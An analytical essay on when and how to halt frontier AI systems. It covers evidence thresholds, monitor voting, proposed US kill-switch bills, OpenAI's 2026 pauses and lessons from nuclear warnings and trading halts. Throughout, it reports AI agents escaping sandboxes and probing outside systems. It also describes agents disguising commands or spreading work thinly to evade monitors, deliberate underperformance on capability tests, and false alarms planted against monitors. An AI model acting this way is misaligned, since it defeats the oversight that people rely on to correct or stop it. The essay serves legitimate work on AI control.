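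Warnings can still be wrong. In 2018, for example, an emergency worker in Hawaii mistakenly sent the public a missile alert. Knight-Boyle expects new problems, such as missiles that can change course in flight and cyberattacks on modernised warning systems.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A false launch can't be undone, but a company can usually restart work after a false halt, so ordering a launch should require more certainty. Suppose that a mistaken nuclear launch is 1,000 times as bad as losing the chance to fire the ICBMs before impact. By the earlier rule for comparing harms, the president should fire only if the odds of a real attack are better than 1,000 to 1, a probability of about 99.9 per cent. With AI, failing to halt when the danger is real is usually worse than halting by mistake, so much weaker evidence can be enough.

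In June 1980, a US military duty controller could order bomber crews to start their engines on a single unconfirmed warning, but only the president could order an attack. Hart and Goldwater thought starting the engines was prudent, because the bombers needed every minute to escape and could easily stand down. Pausing an AI test is more like starting the engines than launching an attack, so it makes sense to let a junior engineer order it.

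The US military also sets different thresholds for different kinds of warning that rely on some of the same satellites. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes US rules from 2011, which may since have changed. For missiles fired at troops in a regional war, the rules allowed more false reports in exchange for speed, because a warning mainly helps people protect themselves. Warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States had to be unambiguous. An AI company could similarly set two thresholds on one monitor, a low one for pausing a single test and a much higher one for shutting down a public service.

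Reversible steps still carry risks. After the November 1979 alarm, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter about the danger of such errors. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, and a US defence official could not promise they wouldn't. A halt at one AI company probably wouldn't set off anything so serious, though other companies might react to it. Some halts are also harder to reverse, for example if hospitals have come to depend on the model.

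Another difference is what acting early achieves. Firing ICBMs does not stop the warheads already on their way. Its value lies in retaliation and, above all, in deterring an enemy from attacking. An AI halt can prevent the harm itself, which is a stronger reason to act early. But deterrence, which is much of the case for launch on warning, has no clear counterpart when a company stops its own model.

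The deadlines also differ in how predictable they are. A missile's flight time depends on physics and geography, so planners know roughly how long they have and can design their sensors and procedures around it. Nobody knows how quickly an AI danger will develop. In July 2026, OpenAI had more than three days to protect Hugging Face's data but less than three hours to protect its own secrets. A designer who borrowed a ten-minute deadline from nuclear planning would often give up useful evidence for no reason, though some AI dangers may leave even less time.

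Nuclear warning sensors also have a better-defined target than AI monitoring does. A missile launch has a familiar heat signature and a predictable path, so operators can check one against the other. An AI agent can cause harm in many ways, some of which nobody has seen before, and it may try to look harmless. Warnings about AI will therefore probably be harder to confirm than the nuclear record suggests.

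Survivable forces have a closer counterpart in AI, which is containment. A president with submarines at sea can wait for better evidence because an attack won't destroy the ability to respond. A company with strong containment can also wait, because an agent that can't reach the internet or any valuable password can do little harm while engineers investigate. Like moving the submarines further away, containment adds time without requiring a better monitor. But the time is only as reliable as the containment, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that was supposed to hold them. A company that can't verify its containment should plan for the shorter time it would have without it.

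Hart and Goldwater also recommended separating the job of judging whether there is an attack from that of responding to one. The two jobs require different judgements under great pressure, and someone doing both might let the available response influence how they read the evidence. An AI company could have one team assess the alert and another decide on the halt, as long as the handover doesn't take too much of the available time. For a short pause of a single test, separating the jobs is probably not worth the delay.

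### Sabotaging a rival's AI project on a warning

The nuclear comparison is much closer when one state tries to stop another state's AI project by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to disable a rival's project if it threatens to produce AI vastly more powerful than their own. They argue that a rival in control of such an AI could threaten other states' survival, and that the AI itself could do so if the rival lost control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

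*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. The threat of sabotage alone might deter states from provocative projects. But this deterrence would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and had the means to sabotage it.

That visibility may be hard to get. A state might see a rival buying chips, moving scientists or building a large data centre, but an ordinary commercial project could involve all of these. No equivalent of radar can confirm a dangerous AI within ten minutes. The rival could invite inspectors to settle the matter, but if it fears sabotage, it has good reason not to show outsiders where its project is vulnerable.

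The target could misread events as well. Large computer systems break down for many innocent reasons. In a crisis, a government might mistake a failed training run for an attack, just as NORAD was prepared to treat a lost sensor as the work of saboteurs. The government might then retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that building an advanced AI takes months or years, so states have far longer to check than a president facing missiles. That advantage would shrink if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly. States could also run out of time if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns they may. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, and that would be dangerously unstable.

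A state that expected its rival's defences to improve would have a reason to sabotage the rival's AI project before better security made that impossible. A president with vulnerable silos faces much the same pressure to launch missiles before an incoming strike destroys them. The state could therefore act on weak evidence even though the AI was still months from completion.

How much evidence a state should need depends on what it plans to do. A brief disruption that engineers can repair is closer to a halt, though it is still an attack on another country and could provoke retaliation. Bombing a data centre would kill people and could start a war between nuclear powers. A state should be nearly certain before doing that, as it should before a nuclear launch, and no current way of monitoring a rival's AI work comes close to providing that certainty.

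## Confirming a warning and deciding who must prove what

A missile officer who doubts a satellite warning can check it against radar. An AI company has no equally good second instrument, so it has to check different kinds of warnings against each other, some of which are much slower or easier to fake than others. It also needs a rule for warnings that staff cannot confirm or dismiss in time.

### Four kinds of warning

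The speeds below are rough estimates, and they assume that somebody is already watching the right activity.

| Warning | Speed | Innocent explanation | How to fake or hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test result | Days to months | The model passes the test but couldn't do the real thing | A model deliberately does badly |
| Unauthorised action seen by a monitor | Seconds to minutes | Odd but permitted work | An agent disguises its commands, or an intruder plants suspicious ones |
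| Unusual computing use | Minutes to hours | A bug, or a new project | An agent spreads its work thinly, or an outsider floods a service |
| Report from staff or a partner | Hours to weeks | The person saw only part of what happened | Somebody forges a message or makes a malicious accusation |

A capability test shows what a model could do, regardless of what it is doing now. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls a capability threshold a "tripwire". One example is the ability to advise a non-expert on making a catastrophic biological weapon. Most tests are much easier than giving that advice. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but passing doesn't establish that a model has it.

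Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

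Such tests take too long to confirm an alert that leaves only hours to act. They are more useful beforehand, for deciding how little other evidence should be enough to stop a particular model.

Monitors can provide strong evidence quickly, for instance when an agent uses a password that nobody gave it. Unusual computing use is weaker evidence because it reveals little about the purpose of the work. But it is hard for an agent to do something large without using a lot of computing power, even if it can disguise its commands.

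Staff and partners can supply facts that aren't in any log, such as whether a test was supposed to have internet access. Their reports are also the easiest to fake, since a forged email may be enough. Calling the supposed sender will expose most forgeries, but it won't show whether a genuine sender is mistaken.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had received three of these four kinds of warning. Staff saw the agents' message board in late May, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and heavy use broke the package service on 5 July. A rule to halt after any two of the four kinds would have stopped the tests on 27 June, 11 days before the agents reached the internet in July, but only if somebody had been counting warnings across the whole company.

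### Letting the monitors vote

Chemical plants have a similar problem with their pressure gauges. If a shutdown depends on a single gauge, a false high reading can halt production for no reason, and restarting a plant carries its own risks. If that gauge sticks and misses a real rise in pressure, a tank may burst. Engineers therefore often install three gauges and set the plant to shut down when any two read too high, which they call two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting.

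Suppose an AI company has three independent monitors, each with a 90 per cent hit rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. In a dangerous period, the chance that all three go off is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent. The chance that exactly two go off is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 24.3 per cent, because any one of the three could be the one that stays silent. The chance that at least two go off is therefore 97.2 per cent. In a safe period, the same calculation with 5 per cent in place of 90 per cent gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.7 per cent.

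| Alarms needed for a halt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate with a shared fault in 2% of periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

If each period is a week, requiring one alarm causes about seven false halts a year, and requiring two causes one every two or three years. Two-of-three voting catches more dangers than a single monitor and raises fewer false alarms, increasing the separation, d′, from about 2.9 to 4.4. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false halts, but it misses more than a quarter of real dangers.

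A two-of-three vote takes longer than acting on one alarm because it has to wait for a second. A designer must also decide how long each alarm counts towards the vote. The rule that would have stopped OpenAI's tests on 27 June works only if a report from May still counts a month later. If alarms in the example count for a month instead of a week, the chance of a false halt in any four weeks rises from about 3 per cent to 9 per cent, because unrelated false alarms have more time to coincide.

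### When the monitors share a fault

These figures depend on the monitors making their mistakes independently. Suppose that in 2 per cent of periods, one fault misleads all three at once. It might be a corrupted log that they all read, or a maintenance job that looks suspicious to all of them. The two-of-three rule then raises a false alarm in all of those periods and in 0.7 per cent of the others:

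0.02 + (0.98 × 0.00725) = 0.027, or about 2.7 per cent

The false-alarm rate is now nearly four times as high, though each monitor is almost as accurate as before. If the 2 per cent is already part of each monitor's 5 per cent, the rate is slightly lower, about 2.3 per cent.

With the shared fault, requiring a third alarm no longer helps much either. Suppose that one week in 1,000 is dangerous. If the monitors are independent, a halt is justified about 12 per cent of the time under the two-of-three rule and about 85 per cent of the time when all three alarms are required. With the shared fault, both figures fall to about 3.5 per cent, and the stricter rule still misses far more dangers.

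Shared faults can also hide dangers. If an agent can disguise its actions so that all three monitors miss the same 5 per cent of dangerous periods, no voting rule can catch more than 95 per cent of them.

Plant engineers use gauges of different types to reduce common-cause failures, in which several gauges fail for the same reason. An AI company can similarly have one monitor read the agent's reasoning, another track passwords and a third measure network traffic from outside the agent's machines.

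The company can also test for shared faults by counting how often two monitors both go off during harmless test runs. If the monitors are independent and each has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, both should go off in only two or three of 1,000 runs. With the shared fault in the example, both would go off in about 22. A company that sees a count that high should look for the common cause before it buys a fourth monitor.

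### What to do with an unresolved warning

Even a good confirmation rule leaves some warnings unresolved at the deadline. A company can stop the work unless somebody shows the warning is false, as OpenAI does with its 30-minute rule, or stop only once somebody confirms the danger. The choice matters only for unresolved warnings, because both defaults lead to the same action when the evidence is clear.

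When one of 19 unresolved alerts is real, stopping by default is worthwhile if missing that danger would be more than 18 times as bad as one false halt. A company can estimate its own ratio of false to real alerts from records of how its unresolved alerts turned out, although some will stay in dispute.

If "confirmed" means more likely than not, the standard in most American civil cases, the threshold rule implies that a missed danger is no worse than a false halt. That assumption is hard to defend when the halt is a brief pause in a test, but it could be reasonable when the halt shuts down a service that hospitals use.

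The default also affects the developer's incentive to cooperate. The developer usually has the logs, so if a government must confirm a danger before ordering a halt, a developer that wants to keep working benefits from handing them over slowly. It has a reason to answer quickly if work instead stops until it responds to the warning.

Some warnings cannot be disproved. Nobody can prove from logs that an agent has no hidden aims, so an order to stop until somebody rules them out could last forever. If stopping is the default, its designer should therefore specify in advance what would be enough to clear the warning.

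The default can also change during a halt. The person ordering the halt would need only a credible warning to start it, but would have to prove the danger to extend it beyond a fixed time. This seems better than using either default throughout, because a short false halt usually does little damage and the evidence should improve while the work is stopped.

### The FRONTIER Act

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch and when that would be justified. Two bills introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026 give different answers.

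The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with certain weapons, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

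The standard of evidence rises over time. For a provisional order, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides the risk is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

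If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define "adequate", so it leaves open how probable the danger must be. The hearing officer works for the department that issued the order. Except on constitutional claims, courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one. If a mistaken order lapses after 45 days, a court may never rule on whether it was lawful.

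The bill allows for false halts at the start but makes them harder to prolong. It is much stricter about how large the danger must be. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the four kinds of incident that developers would have to report require no harm, whereas a halt requires the risk of a very large event. The July breach would probably not have qualified for a halt unless the Secretary could show that the agents' next attack might do $1 billion of damage.

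The reporting deadlines are also slow for an emergency. A developer would have 72 hours to tell the government about a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the licensed outside organisations that assess the largest developers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. In July, the whole window for protecting Hugging Face's data was 77 hours, so the developer would still have to make the first stop itself.

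### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no damage and include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

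Read literally, this includes very small incidents, such as an agent disguising one harmless command. The bill requires the Secretary's response to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a whole service over something so minor. But it sets no standard of proof, doesn't require the Secretary to warn the company before issuing an order, and sets no time limit on the order.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
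|---|---|---|
| Ground for an order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Covered incident that has already happened |
| Evidence | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Secretary's determination |
| Notice beforehand | Yes, unless the risk is too urgent | None required |
| Appeal to the department | Apply within 10 days; ruling within 30 days of applying | Petition within 48 hours; ruling within 5 days of petitioning |
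| Appeal to a court | After a final order | Within 60 days of the order |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; for wilful violations, 10 years in prison | $20 million a day |

Appealing doesn't suspend the order under either bill. Suppose the government serves a mistaken order on 1 March and the company objects the same day. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would get an answer by 6 March, and silence would count as a refusal. After a refusal, only a court or a change of mind by the Secretary would end the halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could ask the Secretary to withdraw the order and get an answer by 15 March, or ask for a hearing and get a ruling by 31 March.

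The AI Kill Switch Act therefore errs towards missing dangers before the first incident, because nobody can use it to prevent that incident. After an incident, it errs towards false halts and halts that outlast the danger. However, the company would have to preserve the model and the records of its activity, which would help people establish later whether the order was right.

The definition of a covered incident also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, the incident behind the bill, began inside such a test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that agents on the public internet are no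 longer in one. The company could answer that "other structured testing" has no such condition. Congress could avoid this dispute by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts outside its test environment.

### Where the powers stand

Neither bill is law. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed will need to be reintroduced. Lieu will then join the leadership of the new Democratic majority.

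Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, released a new summary of the bill on 19 November under which stronger state laws would remain in force. The full revised text had not appeared by 29 November, so the emergency powers described above come from the July version.

That version would also be the only legal way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done when it used them in June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act could also conflict with this rule, unless Congress added an express reference to it.

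In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a separate Senate proposal, when no vote was expected soon. In November, three House members published an outline for broader legislation (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

California may act first. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, directed a state agency to send him recommendations by 16 November. The recommendations were to cover whether the state could require a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works, and whether developers should have to report more kinds of loss of control. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver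 on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

The deadline has passed, but the order doesn't require Newsom to publish the recommendations. It gives nobody the power to halt a model, and it doesn't require the recommendations to cover what evidence should justify using the switch. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have stopped California from requiring the independent verification, because it barred new state rules on outside audits.

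Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from its own evaluation, so the burden of proof is mostly on the Commission. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can skip this in urgent cases. The procedure suits a danger that develops over months. It is less clear how a power to restrict sales would apply to a model that a company is still testing internally.

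### Attacks on the switch

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, argues that a compulsory kill switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access, in 1993, and researchers found a serious flaw in that access a year later. The article concedes that the chip endangered private messages, whereas a kill switch endangers the availability of a service. But it expects banks, power grids and water systems to depend on AI agents, so anyone who captured the switch could disrupt them all. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, as its title suggests.

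One reply is that the AI Kill Switch Act gives the government no access to the models. The Secretary would send an order to the company, which would carry it out with its own controls. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and so can an intruder who takes over those servers. The bill therefore adds less risk than the comparison with the Clipper Chip suggests.

The switch may still add some risk, because a tool that can stop every copy of a model within two minutes is more useful to an attacker than a dozen separate controls. The risk would be greater with chips that stop unless they keep receiving a message from the authorities, since an attacker would only have to block the message. The bill does tell the Secretary to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup system or an earlier model. Without a backup, an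 attack on the switch could be as damaging as CyberScoop fears.

CyberScoop also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI agents if Washington can have them shut down. That would cost American companies sales, but rejecting the bill wouldn't remove the problem, since the June 2026 order led Anthropic to take two models offline without any such law.

### Setting off a halt with false evidence

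An attacker may be able to trigger a halt with a false warning, without breaking into the switch. A rival company could send a false report just before a product launch, or a hostile state could plant suspicious commands in a developer's logs. Someone planning a cyberattack might want to halt the AI system that defends the target. An AI agent could also raise false alarms about the model that monitors it.

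Voting makes it harder to force a halt with a fake alarm. Suppose an attacker can fake an alarm from one of the three monitors in the earlier example. If any one alarm is enough, the attacker can force a halt every time. Under the two-of-three rule, the attacker also needs a false alarm from one of the other two, which happens in about 10 per cent of periods.

If the attacker silences one monitor instead, the two-of-three rule still catches 81 per cent of dangers, while a rule that needs all three alarms catches none. A designer who expects sabotage in both directions therefore has a strong reason to choose the two-of-three rule, but the rule gives no such protection if the attacker can alter a log that all three monitors read.

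If work stops until somebody disproves a warning, an attacker will look for accusations that take a long time to disprove. If work stops only after confirmation, an attacker who wants a dangerous agent to keep running can hide or destroy the evidence. Starting with a short stop and then requiring proof limits what either attacker can gain.

Reports from outsiders need particular care. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident. The government would have to review every report from a developer but could choose which public reports to review, and no report would trigger a halt automatically. That seems right, because an anonymous tip can be a good reason to look at the logs but shouldn't count as a vote until there is evidence from another source.

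The order itself also needs checking, since the agent shut itself down for a stranger using a copied display name. The person who receives an order can call back on a number agreed in advance. A five-minute call would have used about 3 per cent of the time available on 19 July. The company could require two people in different organisations to confirm an order to shut down a public service, so that an attacker would have to deceive or bribe both. The extra delay probably isn't worth it for a pause in a single test.

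## Choosing how much to stop and for how long

Pausing one agent for an hour by mistake is a nuisance, but cutting off a model that thousands of businesses use could do more damage than some of the dangers a halt might prevent. The evidence required for a halt should therefore depend on how much it stops and for how long. Keeping the first stop small makes it possible to act early, on less evidence.

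Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish narrow interventions, such as blocking one network address, from broad ones, such as cutting the connections between many addresses. Both kinds exist at every level of the system, from chips to software. The person ordering a halt should look for the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will end the incident.

### Who pays for a false halt

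The restart times below are rough estimates.

| What stops | Who bears most of the cost | How quickly work can resume |
|---|---|---|
| One agent session | The person or team using it | Minutes, if the software saved the agent's progress |
| One training or test run | The developer, whose chips and staff sit idle | Hours to days, from the last saved copy of the model |
| All of a developer's frontier research | The developer and its investors | Days to weeks, one type of work at a time |
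| Public access to a model | Customers, and people who rely on those customers | Minutes to switch it back on, longer to repair what broke |
| Every frontier developer | Everyone who uses AI or would have gained from it | Weeks or more, since nobody wants a rival to restart first |

A developer that halts its own research by mistake bears most of the harm itself, whereas mistakenly halting public access mostly harms customers, who had no say in the decision. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and urges organisations to plan for one.

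The disruption from a halt isn't proportional to its length. Customers can wait out a ten-minute outage, but after a week many of them will have moved to a rival. Even a very short halt disrupts a training run, because restarting thousands of chips takes work.

Halting every frontier developer would be the most damaging mistake, partly because the tools for it are imprecise. Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), list the technical means a government might use, such as tracking AI chips, monitoring data centres and preventing models from leaking. In 2025 they saw no technological obstacle to imposing controls on data centres. But they thought there were not even functional prototypes of chips that enforce limits on their own use, or of software that checks or restricts what a chip is working on. A government that halted every developer would therefore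 probably have to stop a lot of harmless work as well.

### Why a cheaper halt can come sooner

Under the threshold formula, a halt is worthwhile when the odds of danger exceed the loss from a false halt divided by the harm the halt would prevent. A halt that would cause a tenth of the loss but prevent the same harm is therefore worthwhile at a tenth of the odds.

Suppose an agent might do $100 million of damage. If pausing its session by mistake costs $1,000, the pause is worthwhile once the odds that the threat is real reach 1 to 100,000. If cutting off public access by mistake costs $50 million, that halt is worthwhile only once the odds reach 1 to 2, or a probability of 33 per cent.

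Evidence takes time to arrive, so the cheaper halt also comes earlier. Say the odds start at one in a million and a real danger produces 0.5 nats of evidence an hour, as in the earlier examples. On average, the evidence justifies pausing the session after about five hours and cutting off the public after about 26. The gap follows from the two costs:

time saved = ln(cost of the larger halt / cost of the smaller halt) / information gained per hour

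Here the larger halt costs 50,000 times as much, so the smaller one can start about 22 hours sooner. Each tenfold cut in the cost of a halt lets it start nearly five hours sooner. A company that can't improve its monitor can still act earlier by making its halts cheaper.

### A plan with steps, time limits and restarts

The table sets out a graduated halt. All the figures are invented, and each cost is for a halt that lasts until it expires. The first four rows are for a danger that would do $100 million of damage.

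| What stops | Cost of a false halt | Probability of danger needed | Expires after | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent session | $1,000 | 0.001% | 1 hour | An engineer explains the alert |
| One training or test run | $100,000 | 0.1% | 1 day | The team finds the cause and fixes it |
| All research use of the model | $5 million | 5% | 1 week | Each type of work passes a security check |
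| Public access, with an older model in its place | $10 million | 9% | 3 days | People outside the product team confirm the fix |
| Every frontier developer | $5 billion | 5%, for a $100 billion danger | 3 days | Outside assessors find the danger over, or confined to certain models |

Stopping every developer would never be worthwhile against a $100 million danger, so the last row is based on a much larger one, such as agents spreading from company to company.

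An expiry time keeps a halt from continuing just because nobody has ended it. But a halt that lapsed automatically could release a dangerous agent while the person in charge was asleep. It is safer to require a named person to either restart the work or extend the halt when the time expires. If nobody decides, a test can stay halted with little harm, while a public service can continue on the older model.

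The same formula determines how much evidence an extension needs. If keeping all research stopped for another three weeks would cost $30 million, the company should be at least 23 per cent sure of the danger. All these limits are far shorter than the 45 days that a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act.

A company can also throttle a model, slowing it without stopping it. At a tenth of the speed, OpenAI's agents on 19 July would have taken more than a day to get from the alert to the stored secrets. Each action would have produced the same amount of evidence, but people would have had ten times as long to read it. Throttling wouldn't help once an agent had started an ordinary program that ran without the agent.

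### Falling back to an older model

An AI company can keep an older, weaker model ready to take over from one it has to halt, much as hospitals keep generators for power cuts. In the example, a fallback cuts the cost of wrongly stopping public access from $50 million to $10 million. That lowers the probability required for a halt from 33 to 9 per cent and lets the halt start about three hours sooner.

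Suppose a bank uses a new model to look for fraud, and the developer suspects that copies of the model are working together to attack its customers. The developer could send the bank's requests to the previous model, with instructions already adapted for that model, while the bank assigned extra staff to the most suspicious payments. The fallback would catch less fraud than the new model but much more than nothing.

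Switching to an older model during a halt takes preparation. The developer has to keep enough chips available for the older model, and customers have to check that their software still works with it. Sending it a small share of requests every month would reveal many of the problems before an emergency.

The older model must also be free of the fault that caused the halt. If both models learned the same bad behaviour from similar training, switching to the older one achieves little. A fallback also would not fix a flaw in a service that both models use, like the package service that OpenAI's agents took over in July. For some tasks the older model may be too weak to trust, and the customer will need trained people or simpler software instead.

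### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

OpenAI used both narrow and broad halts in the summer of 2026. The narrowest came in July, when it stopped internal access to one model trained for long tasks and used the model's failures to build new tests.

The response to the Hugging Face breach was much broader. OpenAI paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited and secure way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. Forlini reports that work on customer products continued throughout.

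By 18 August, the two-week pause in reinforcement learning had ended. Smaller training runs and evaluations were going ahead, partly to test the new safeguards, but the largest planned run was not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant amount of work on Astra and on cybersecurity also remained paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first, which is sensible because that research may help the rest restart.

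OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This estimate excludes idle research time, which may well have cost more.

Part of the pause rested on a suspicion about Astra that later evidence supported. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that the model met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This makes the precaution look reasonable, though it doesn't show that Astra would have done any harm without it. Semafor reported that the release would also be gradual, with OpenAI at first offering GPT-6 Astra only to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems.

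A second broad pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

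On 25 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models but kept ChatGPT and its public API running. It said it would resume after confirming its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. However, it will not resume the affected training run, and plans a new one with more work on alignment. So even an easily reversible halt may lead a company to abandon the work it stopped. OpenAI expects that it will have to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

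Both broad pauses had conditions for restarting but no public expiry date. Leaving out the date is acceptable when a company stops its own research, because the company has a strong reason to resume. A government halting someone else's work has less reason to lift the halt quickly, so an expiry date matters more.

### What trading halts show

Stock exchanges have used graduated halts for decades. The United States introduced its version, called circuit breakers, in 1988, after share prices fell 22.6 per cent in one day. The halts give traders time to take in information, but they have sometimes made matters worse.

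China's version lasted four days. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, says that trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of large Chinese companies rose or fell by more than 5 per cent, and for the day if the change exceeded 7 per cent. The rule ended trading early on Monday 4 January 2016, the first day it was in use, and again on Thursday 7 January. DW's *China shares trade suspended* reports that on the Thursday, prices reached the 7 per cent limit one minute after the first halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had amplified the market's swings.

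Economists had already described how this could happen. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier, which can exaggerate price movements. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled this "magnet effect". Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever the news, so some sell as prices approach the limit. Their selling pushes prices down further and makes the halt more likely.

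Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, describes a test of the model on American stock-index futures traded between 2013 and 2020. As the market got closer to a halt, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading increased. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than it looks, because traders are likely to be nervous after a large fall with or without a circuit breaker.

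The American halts of March 2020 went much better than the Chinese ones. The US rule stops trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7 per cent and again after 13 per cent, and closes the market for the day only at 20 per cent. As the pandemic spread, the market reached the 7 per cent limit on four days. Prices fell further after every restart, but never far enough to reach the 13 per cent limit. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without doing harm, and finds no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. It draws no conclusion about the 20 per cent limit, which the market has never reached.

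Exchanges and trading firms wrote that report about their own rule, so its findings call for a little caution. WFE, an industry group for exchanges, also found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more mixed effects. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, but the halts encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares. Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of malfunctioning and would probably have been fine without the halts. If so, the halts were false alarms that did little damage because they were short.

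The gap between the limits may explain much of the contrast. China's limits were two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day, so a trader who saw the first halt had good reason to sell as soon as it ended. The United States had made a similar mistake in October 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour after prices fell about 4.5 per cent, then closed for the day when the fall reached about 7 per cent. The industry concluded that the limits were too low and too close together, and that the threat of closure may have added to the selling.

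China's limits were also low for such a volatile market. BOFIT reports that they would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer, whereas the main US index had fallen by 7 per cent during a day only 16 times since 1962. But the limits may not have caused all of that week's selling, because a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, which gave investors another reason to sell.

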